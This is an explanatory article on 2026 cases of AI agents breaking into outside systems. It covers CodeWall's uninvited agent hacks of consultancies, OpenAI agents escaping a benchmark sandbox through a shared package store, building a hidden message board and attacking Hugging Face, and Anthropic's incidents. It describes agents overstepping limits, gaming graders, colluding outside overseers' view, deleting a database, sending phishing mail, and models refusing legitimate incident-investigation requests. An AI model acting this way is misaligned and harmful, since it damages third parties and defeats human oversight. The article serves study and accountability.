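# When AI Systems Break Into Other Companies: Disclosure, Dual Use and Normalisation

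## What does it mean for an AI system to break into another company's systems?

An AI system breaks into another company's systems when it gets into that company's computers, accounts or data without permission. Security specialists call this unauthorised access, whatever the intent. Several such cases came to light in 2026. A security startup said its AI agent had got into a system at the consultancy McKinsey, which had not hired the startup. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and then Meta and Google confirmed intrusions by their own AI systems.

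An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model only produces text, but a surrounding program treats some of that text as a command, runs it, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. In its later assessment of its own cases, Anthropic (2026) estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody approves the individual steps, so a person can start an intrusion without choosing to or knowing that it is happening.

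### The basic terms

Pell's, an invented bakery chain, sells through a website. Its shop software, made by a small supplier, shows an invoice to anyone who asks, without checking whose invoice it is. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system should forbid. A short program that uses it to collect every customer's invoice is an exploit. While the supplier doesn't know about the flaw or hasn't yet fixed it, the flaw is a zero-day, and Pell's has no update to install that would protect it.

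Many break-ins require only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that require no login. The models relied on such methods in the three cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

A developer who wants to know whether its agent could find the invoice flaw should test it on a copy of Pell's shop, with made-up customers, rather than on the shop itself. The copy runs inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model away from the internet and other systems. The developer hides a piece of text (the flag) somewhere in the copy and tells the agent to fetch it. This is called a capture-the-flag exercise, and the format comes from contests between people. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), a member of Anthropic's in-house hacking team entered Claude on a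 whim in one such contest, PicoCTF, which is for school and college students.

A flag makes marking simple because the agent either has the text or does not. Developers also tend not to specify the method, because they want to see what the agent comes up with.

### Why developers test with the safeguards off

Released models come with filters, usually classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block things like malware. If a model scores badly on a test of hacking ability with these filters on, the developer cannot tell whether it is incapable or only blocked. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) explains that it runs such tests without the production classifiers to estimate the most a model can do, and uses the result to design the safeguards for release.

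The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, went further and also left internet access open, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes both choices as common practice in the field.

The phrase "safeguards off" is imprecise. Anthropic removed the classifiers and monitoring but says its models kept their safety training, meaning the dispositions that training had built into them. In its first statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) described models with "reduced cyber refusals", which sounds as if the models themselves were less likely to refuse, and perhaps more than a filter had changed.

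Either way, preventing break-ins now depends mostly on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. It adds that cyber tests favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. That volume matters because break-ins are rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered outside systems, or about one in 23,500. The exercises varied, so that average is crude, but a tester who had watched a few hundred runs would probably not have seen a break-in.

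### How training can reward a forbidden route

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually automatic) scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. If the grader scores cheating as highly as skilled work, training reinforces both.

The standard example of what researchers call reward hacking is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle, collecting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reuses this example. Nishan Mills of La Trobe University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* (2026), likened reward hacking to a student cheating on a test.

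Suppose a training task asks an agent to add up Pell's invoices for March, but someone has forgotten to supply the invoices. An honest attempt scores nothing, while one that pries into a neighbouring machine and finds the answer sheet scores full marks, so training reinforces the prying.

OpenAI accidentally set a similar task. It reports that on 8 May 2026 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked files, but had no internet access to open them. After reasoning at length, the agent tried and failed to compromise a shared internal service to get out. In another case, an agent told to recreate a software package used a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface to copy the original, and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging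 Face intrusion. On the cause, the company says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

Anthropic tried to test the causal link directly by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments that reviewers or monitors had found open to cheating. It then placed the model in simulated scenarios, in which a second language model faked the outcome of every command. The cheating-trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated third parties. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

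Rewarding cheating can therefore produce a model that breaks into systems, at least in simulation. It is less clear whether this explains the real cases. In Anthropic's worst case, one of the model's faults was a habit of explaining away evidence that the target was real. Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of this habit and found no single root cause, and the habit had not become more common over the course of reinforcement learning.

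### Four kinds of case

The cases differ in who wanted an intrusion, and against whom.

Sometimes a security firm deliberately uses its agent to break into an outside company's systems, as in the McKinsey case. In the bakery example, a stranger would send an agent into the real Pell's systems and call afterwards to report the invoice flaw. The stranger may mean well and the report may be useful, but Pell's never agreed to the break-in.

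In a second group of cases, the developer wants the model to attack a fake target in a cyber test, but the model reaches real systems. The Hugging Face incident belongs in this group. The models there escaped the test environment through a zero-day vulnerability. In tests built by Irregular, an outside company that runs exercises for AI developers, a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, while in AISI's testing the connection was deliberate. OpenAI (2026) reported that the name of a fictional target in one of Irregular's exercises happened to match a real domain, and the model exploited the real website.

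No evidence suggests that anyone at the developers wanted these outside organisations attacked. Vanessa Teague of the University of New South Wales told the Science Media Centre that the Hugging Face attack was an unintended consequence of OpenAI's instructions. Albert Zomaya of the University of Sydney objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests that the system had developed its own motive.

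It is harder to say what the models were doing instead. Anthropic first said that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It later withdrew some of this account, because it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had written that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise anyway. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran it from points in the transcript with stronger signs that it was not, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic did not find any goal beyond the assigned task in these runs.

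In other cases, models intrude on outside sites during training or while doing another job, without anyone having asked for a real or simulated attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes agents on a web-research exercise that used public wikis to swap thousands of messages. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, examined hundreds of malicious packages uploaded on 11 May 2026 to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. They concluded that agents on web-lookup tasks had uploaded the packages, and they believe the agents were OpenAI's. Milder cases include Claude submitting real forms and working around site restrictions during tests and internal use, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal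 Tests*. For judging the risk from ordinary agents, these are arguably the more worrying cases, even where the damage was small, because a developer cannot explain them by saying it had told the model to hack something.

Last, a customer may deliberately use a model to attack others, against the developer's intentions. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored operation had abused Claude Code, its programming agent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* lists a commentary on the case that also covers security specialists' scepticism about Anthropic's claims. Most people who worried about AI and hacking had this kind of deliberate misuse in mind. AISI now also considers the harm that agents may do inside a laboratory or a privileged test when they go beyond what anyone authorised.

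### Permission and scope

People break into companies legitimately every day, because the companies ask them to. Some work under contract, and others respond to a bug bounty, which is a standing public offer to pay for reports of flaws. The organisation publishes rules with the offer, chiefly a scope that sets out which systems outsiders may test and by what methods. Pell's might open its website to testers, keep its payroll off limits, and ask anyone who finds a flaw to stop once they have shown that it exists. Testers have permission only if they keep to those terms, so entering the payroll system would be unauthorised, however good the report. Pell's also cannot authorise anyone to test its supplier's machines, because they belong to the supplier.

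Cyber tests of AI also use the term "scope". AISI's instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope but, according to OpenAI, did not specify how the agents could and could not use the open internet. The prompts in Anthropic's four known cases set no scope. They instead described the model's environment, incorrectly, as having no internet access.

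Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." The change is small but sensible. If a model has been told that it has no internet access and then gets online because a technical barrier fails, it has a reason to dismiss whatever it finds there as part of the test. An instruction not to access the internet still applies after the barrier fails.

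However, the owner of the systems sets a bounty's scope, whereas a prompt comes from the developer or tester, who can forbid an agent to touch Pell's systems but cannot authorise it to do so.

### Two senses of disclosure

"Disclosure" has two meanings here. Vulnerability disclosure means telling a system's owner or maker, and later the public, about a flaw. Incident disclosure means telling victims, authorities or the public that a breach has happened.

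The settled routine for reporting flaws is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, who confirms it and prepares a fix. The two agree on a date, and then one or both publish the details so that everyone who uses the software knows to update it. Finders often set a deadline (90 days is common) so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely. If the person who found the invoice flaw published it before a fix was ready, every shop using the same software would be vulnerable until the supplier released one.

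A published flaw normally gets a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to it. By the end of March 2026, 502 organisations were authorised to assign these numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. A disclosure specialist at the European Union's cybersecurity agency said he would welcome AI companies among them.

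Incident disclosure has different readers, such as Pell's customers, who need to know that a stranger has their invoices even if the supplier fixed the flaw yesterday. OpenAI made both sorts of disclosure in July 2026. According to its chronology, it told the software company JFrog on 6 July about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited in a JFrog product running on OpenAI's own network. The Hugging Face intrusion happened days later through a different flaw, and OpenAI disclosed its part in that intrusion on 21 July. A flaw report covers what the maker needs to fix, and it can leave out what an agent did with the flaw and who was affected.

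When an agent gets in through a weak password, there may be no new flaw to report, only the incident itself. The victim may also be unaware of the break-in. Anthropic notified three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Developers and their critics disagree about which events call for an incident disclosure. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident but classed its agents' use of a German wiki as an example of model misalignment, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such examples. RubyGems had reportedly heard nothing from OpenAI by September about the May attack. If that was true, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed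 attack on RubyGems*, either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs or it had found it and chosen not to tell RubyGems, and he thought both possibilities were bad.

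## May a security firm's AI agent attack a company that did not hire it?

A security firm may test a stranger's systems if the owner has said beforehand that outsiders can, and if the firm then keeps to the owner's terms. CodeWall, a London startup that sells automated break-in testing, maintains that it had this permission when its agent got into McKinsey's internal AI platform in February 2026. Its case is weaker than it suggests. Many policies on reporting flaws don't invite anyone to go looking for them, and those that do usually tell the tester to stop on finding one. (Criminal law is a further matter, whatever the owner's policy.)

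### What the agent did at McKinsey

The platform, Lilli, is a chat and search tool that McKinsey launched in 2023 for its more than 43,000 employees. They use it to discuss strategy, client work and mergers, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall gave its agent a domain name but no login.

On 28 February the agent found 22 points in Lilli's programming interface that accepted requests without a login. One of them had an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider insert commands into the queries a program sends to its database. The agent combined this with a second flaw, a missing check on whose records a user may open, the same kind of mistake as the one in Pell's invoices. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and change everything in Lilli's live database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the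 attack cost $20 in tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's head of security asked for detailed evidence, and the company closed the open access points, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the interface's documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

It listed 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts, along with 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research library. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that govern how it answers and what it refuses, so anyone who could write to the database could have altered the advice consultants got from the tool. CodeWall does not report changing anything.

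Many retellings say there were 95 of these prompts. The phrase "95 writable system prompts" comes from Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, whom The Stack quoted. CodeWall itself counted 95 "configs", which include both prompts and model settings.

### Reachable, read or taken

CodeWall's post presents its totals as data "accessible without authentication", which leaves unclear how much of that data the agent opened. The post's teaser on CodeWall's *Research & News* page is less careful and refers to what the agent "extracted".

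The security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, accepts that the flaw was probably real and serious, and takes McKinsey's quick repair as support. But he objects that CodeWall did not distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied out. CodeWall published no screenshots or similar proof, so the 46.5 million could be messages the agent retrieved or only rows it counted. A row count seems more likely, because an agent can count a table's rows without downloading them.

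McKinsey said that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. This statement covers only client information, and it is compatible with most of what CodeWall claimed. CodeWall says that its agent received live data, beginning with an employee's identifier, and read individual employees' search histories, "revealing what people were actively working on". If so, the agent read real people's records, though nobody has said how many.

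Some retellings overstate CodeWall's claim. The consultancy Milliman wrote that the agent was "pulling out" all 46.5 million messages and the "credentials" of 57,000 users, but CodeWall had claimed only that it could reach messages and accounts. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data*, the agent reached 728,000 file names, rather than files. That may be more accurate, because CodeWall itself stressed that the names were sensitive.

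Kiledjian also wanted more detail before accepting that two hours had been enough for full control, since attacks of this type usually extract data slowly. He disputed CodeWall's statement that a changed prompt leaves no log trail, because that depends on what the victim's database records. And he thought the label "AI platform hack" was good marketing for an ordinary failure of web security. CodeWall partly concedes this last point, since its post calls SQL injection one of the oldest kinds of bug.

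His complaint about haste is harder to judge. Publication came nine days after discovery, and he doubted that McKinsey could have established by then whether anyone else had used the flaw. But Price says McKinsey agreed to the date. McKinsey also runs the affected service itself, so publication did not expose other firms still waiting for an update.

### Who picked the target

CodeWall said, as a "fun fact", that the agent itself had suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. Price called the process "fully autonomous", starting with research on the target, in an interview with The Register repeated in Fanatical Futurist's *McKinsey's internal AI gets hacked by researchers using new AI pentest tools* (2026). Kiledjian found this alarming. He wrote that an AI system that decides whom to attack raises questions of control, authorisation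 and liability, and that CodeWall was presenting it as a feature.

Price gave The Stack a more modest account. He said he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organisations that had public disclosure guidelines and met a few other criteria. The model listed candidates, and CodeWall chose one and pointed the agent at it.

CodeWall's later posts show the same division of labour. After McKinsey, CodeWall asked the agent which other consultancy was likely to have the same problems. The agent flagged Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* says "we agreed with the assessment and turned it loose". People at CodeWall made the decision, and saying that the agent chose tends to hide this. Kiledjian's worry still holds for a company that drops the approval step. CodeWall expects companies to drop it, and its McKinsey post predicts that agents "autonomously selecting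 and attacking targets will become the new normal".

The agent had more freedom once an attack was under way. When CodeWall sent it against Jack & Jill, a London recruitment startup, the only instruction was "hack this target", Price said in a CIO.com article reposted in longform.social's *Jack & Jill went up the hill* (2026). He also said that during development the agent ignored its guardrails on CodeWall's internal test targets, deleting an entire database in one case and sending a phishing email, a message meant to trick the recipient, in another. CodeWall says it has since added guardrails and sandboxes. This history matters for a target that never agreed to the test, because at McKinsey the agent could change a live database that thousands of people were using.

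### Does a disclosure policy give permission?

Asked about the legal risk, Price told The Stack that CodeWall had followed McKinsey's published policy on reporting flaws, which it regarded as "explicit authorization to test". He said CodeWall reported the flaw immediately and asked for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action. McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before publication, and Price found them "very amenable and professional".

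This is evidence that CodeWall behaved well afterwards, but not that McKinsey had agreed beforehand. A firm that already had explicit authorisation would have had less need to ask for safe harbour, though a cautious one might ask anyway.

McKinsey runs its programme on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations receive reports of flaws. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, each organisation publishes its own scope and conditions, so being on the platform doesn't show whether a particular system may be tested. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) treats the break-in as part of McKinsey's programme, which it describes as inviting ethical hackers to probe "designated" systems and allowing them to publish once a fix is out.

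This is the best evidence for CodeWall, because it describes an invitation to test and not just an address for reports. But DHInsights does not say whether McKinsey had designated Lilli, which is an internal tool, and Kiledjian pointed out that neither CodeWall's post nor independent reporting had confirmed that it had. CodeWall was entitled to look for the flaw if Lilli was in scope, but otherwise it was like a tester who strays into Pell's payroll.

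A responsible disclosure policy does not necessarily authorise outsiders to test a company's systems. Oliver Wyman's *Responsible Disclosure* page, from another consultancy, welcomes reports but does not authorise active testing without prior written approval. The consulting firm AlixPartners, by contrast, treats research as authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow its policy. An agent that searched only for companies with a disclosure policy would have returned both without distinguishing between them.

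Most large firms may share Oliver Wyman's caution. The grading site diostatus (2026) gave only one of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, a grade reserved for companies that explicitly invite testing. The count is rough because the site graded only 22 of the hundred directly from the text of their policies.

BCG takes a middle position. In the version of its *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* that it was publishing in September 2026, it promises not to sue or call the police over "accessing our systems without authorization" to identify a flaw. BCG still treats the access as unauthorised, and it protects testers only while they keep to its conditions.

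### How far a tester may look

Even when an owner invites testing, the terms usually let testers read very little live data. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign-aid agency, lets researchers view or store nonpublic data only as far as they need to document a possible flaw. They must stop and notify the agency as soon as they find a flaw or exposed data, and delete what they stored once they have reported it. Under the publisher McGraw Hill's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, testers who come across personal information must likewise stop and report it at once, and they may not use other people's accounts.

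A careful tester can often prove a flaw without seeing anyone else's data. At Pell's, she could create two customer accounts and check whether she could view one account's invoice while logged in to the other. If she could, she would have enough for a report, and Pell's could work out from its own records how many customers the flaw exposed.

CodeWall describes its work at McKinsey as "verification-only", with access limited to what it needed to confirm each flaw, "determine the scope and impact" and gather evidence. Determining the impact goes further than MCC or McGraw Hill would allow. By CodeWall's account, the agent went on from the first flaw to inventory the database and reach employees' search histories, and it documented 27 findings. McKinsey's own terms may have been looser, but under terms like MCC's the agent should have stopped much earlier.

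There is still a decent argument for uninvited testing. Price says McKinsey's own tools and its outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner missed it too. Criminals would not have asked permission before exploiting it. McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it, and if CodeWall had not tested Lilli, it might have remained open for longer.

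But a report sent after the first successful query could have given McKinsey nearly all of that benefit. Reading search histories made the published story more striking but did little to help McKinsey fix the flaw. It also involved employees without their consent.

### Three more companies

CodeWall has published accounts of four such break-ins. The table gives the dates from its own timelines, all in 2026.

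| Target | Agent starts or finds first flaw | CodeWall tells the company | Company completes the fix | CodeWall publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 28 February | 1 March | 2 March | 9 March |
| Jack & Jill | 28 February | 5 March | 5 March | 10 March |
| BCG | 12 March | 12 March | 14 March | 31 March |
| Bain | 12 March | 17 March | 19 March | 13 April |

At BCG, the agent found a way to query a data warehouse without logging in. CodeWall cited BCG's disclosure guidelines as its justification and notified BCG the same day. It then published an inventory of 3.17 trillion rows, much of it data BCG had licensed from other companies, including individuals' employment records. It also reported finding the identities of 399 BCG employees matched to the client cases they worked on.

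BCG's September terms exclude third-party data and require testers to stop as soon as they have identified a flaw. If the same terms applied in March, CodeWall probably broke them by compiling that inventory. BCG does not seem to have objected. CodeWall says BCG reviewed several drafts and declined to comment.

The agent went furthest at Bain & Company, the third big strategy consultancy. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* says the agent found a working username and password in a file that the website served to every visitor, and used them to log in. It says the agent then found another injection flaw and mapped out how an attacker could keep access after Bain changed the password. CodeWall reports 9,989 conversations with the platform's chatbot, some of them by staff of Bain's clients. It prints three of the questions with the names blacked out, so a person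 or an AI system at CodeWall must have read those three. This post too describes the testing as "verification-only". CodeWall first emailed Bain five days after the work began.

CodeWall did not cite a disclosure policy in the case of Jack & Jill, a startup Price had come across while looking for a job. In Sowash's March 2026 podcast interview, *Hacking Jack & Jill*, Price confirmed that he had not contacted the company first. He explained that "a lot of these companies" have disclosure policies. When a host suggested that this amounted to an "unofficial invite", he replied, "I guess you could call it that, yes."

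In one respect, though, this was the most careful of the four. According to CodeWall's *AI vs AI*, the agent combined four minor flaws into a way of taking over any company's account on the platform, and proved it by taking over CodeWall's own. That demonstrated the danger without opening another customer's records. On the podcast, Price suggested that the access went further, saying that the agent had "managed to get into the organizations and see the data". The agent also gave itself a synthetic voice, which nobody had asked it to do, and Price said he hadn't known it could speak. It spent 28 rounds trying to get the startup's recruiting bot to reveal its instructions, posing at times as a journalist and as Donald Trump, but the bot refused.

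All four posts end by inviting organisations to become CodeWall's customers, and Price told the podcast that the Jack & Jill piece was part of "our marketing efforts". The footer of CodeWall's website reads, "Our agents won't hack you, promise." The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* called the McKinsey hack a calling card. The company formally launched in October with $4 million in funding. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* presents the hacks of the three consultancies as demonstrations of a product that, for paying customers, works "within authorized scopes".

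### Testing by invitation

A startup can demonstrate its agent on companies that invite testing, such as those that run bug bounty programmes. XBOW, which builds an agent similar to CodeWall's, entered it in such programmes on HackerOne, and in June 2025 it reached first place in the platform's US ranking of testers. XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's findings before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools. The ranking brought XBOW publicity and was arguably better evidence of skill than CodeWall's figures, because the companies receiving the reports could check the findings.

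An invitation doesn't prevent every dispute, as Anthropic found in October 2026. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, ran its agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that the agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It added that the researchers had earlier tried for several days to breach its own software and failed.

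The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the bounty's rules, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 that relays the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully follow them, did not accurately disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem that Anthropic could have managed better.

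Cathedral's agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic and other companies buy from vendors. MCC's policy explicitly places flaws in its vendors' systems out of scope and directs researchers to the vendor. The vendor's own policy then applies, if it has one.

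## How did OpenAI's agents come to break into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on a hacking benchmark when hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents left their sandbox through a flaw in a shared internal service. They then used login credentials that other people had exposed online, along with further flaws, to get into Hugging Face's servers. Agents in OpenAI's research systems had been bypassing their restrictions since May, and some staff had noticed.

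### A benchmark with impossible tasks

The benchmark, ExploitGym, comes from a paper that Willison dates to 11 May 2026. In each task, an agent is given software with a known vulnerability and has to write an exploit for it, then use that exploit to capture a flag. The instructions rule out any other method.

Some of the tasks are impossible. For example, if Pell's invoice flaw can only ever show invoices, nobody can use it to read a file elsewhere on the shop's server, however skilled they are. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of an outside inquiry by the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, states that the benchmark's creators think 30 to 40% of its targets are like this. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the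 tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, which is good evidence that the impossible tasks drove much of what followed.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A model without that training might have given up. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to this model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them run for days. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to start probing their sandboxes.

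The agents had no direct internet access but sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted the store on its own network, and the store could reach the internet, which made it a possible route to the internet for the agents. They could also use it to leave each other messages, because agents that were supposed to work in isolation all shared the same store.

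### Two months of warnings

The agent that failed at the spreadsheet task on 8 May accidentally left a file in Artifactory while trying to break into it. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes, and over time they built what OpenAI calls a message board. They could do this without an exploit because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

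By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

Also on 26 May, OpenAI agents on an unrelated research job found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers six weeks later.

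On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because the responders understood what was happening. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory late on 4 July.

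On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But OpenAI's on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

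Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had found a new way to leave each other notes. OpenAI had closed one route, but the new agents ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available, and deleting the messages could not undo that training.

OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which bears on whether laboratories are coming to treat such breaches as normal. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report lacked self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture. The complaint is fair about 27 June, because OpenAI gives no reason for letting the run continue. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

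### From a note to an attack

Late on 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task concluded that the task was impossible and left a note asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages on the new board.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task from public information about the benchmark, and submitting that flag would have been enough to pass. But the ExploitGym paper describes a second check, on whether the agent captured the flag through the intended vulnerability, and the agents assumed that OpenAI's grader would make it. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents spent days trying to fool it "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI concludes.

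The agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material about the benchmark. PHASEONE10841 found a dataset there containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, a related benchmark. The dataset's owner had restricted access, so PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open without a login. The application gave them freer use of the internet and a base for the attack. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing systems, first to extract internal secrets and then to run their own commands. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined the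 attack.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters of Hugging Face's machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

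The agents also reached some private user data. One agent downloaded a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

Hugging Face recovered a log of 17,613 actions, which its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, dates from 9 to 13 July. The log begins with the takeover of the Modal customer's application, so the number overstates how much the agents did on Hugging Face's own machines. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, so the total is better evidence of the agents' persistence than of the damage they did.

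Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said that whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. However, the agents did alter a private code repository and propose a change to Hugging Face's software, though the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

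The attack faded partly because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to learn of the break-in, when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged it. On 16 July the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in which it described an attack run by autonomous agents. It said it did not know which model powered them, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement.

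To investigate the break-in, Hugging Face's staff needed a language model to analyse the attackers' commands. The safeguards on commercial models blocked these dual-use requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines.

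OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and this, not the attack on Hugging Face, had triggered the alert. The agents gained administrator access to a cluster and reached stored secrets. Some of them ran on another internal model, from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release.

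OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in because its agents had also attacked OpenAI itself. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, so it might eventually have linked the break-in to OpenAI without OpenAI's help. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

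Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the main model's family. On 25 July it halted training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It then found one more version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but such a claim is easy to make after an attack. An earlier alarm would also have achieved little if staff had again let the run continue. OpenAI's new response rule addresses that problem more directly by requiring staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

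### The outside inquiry

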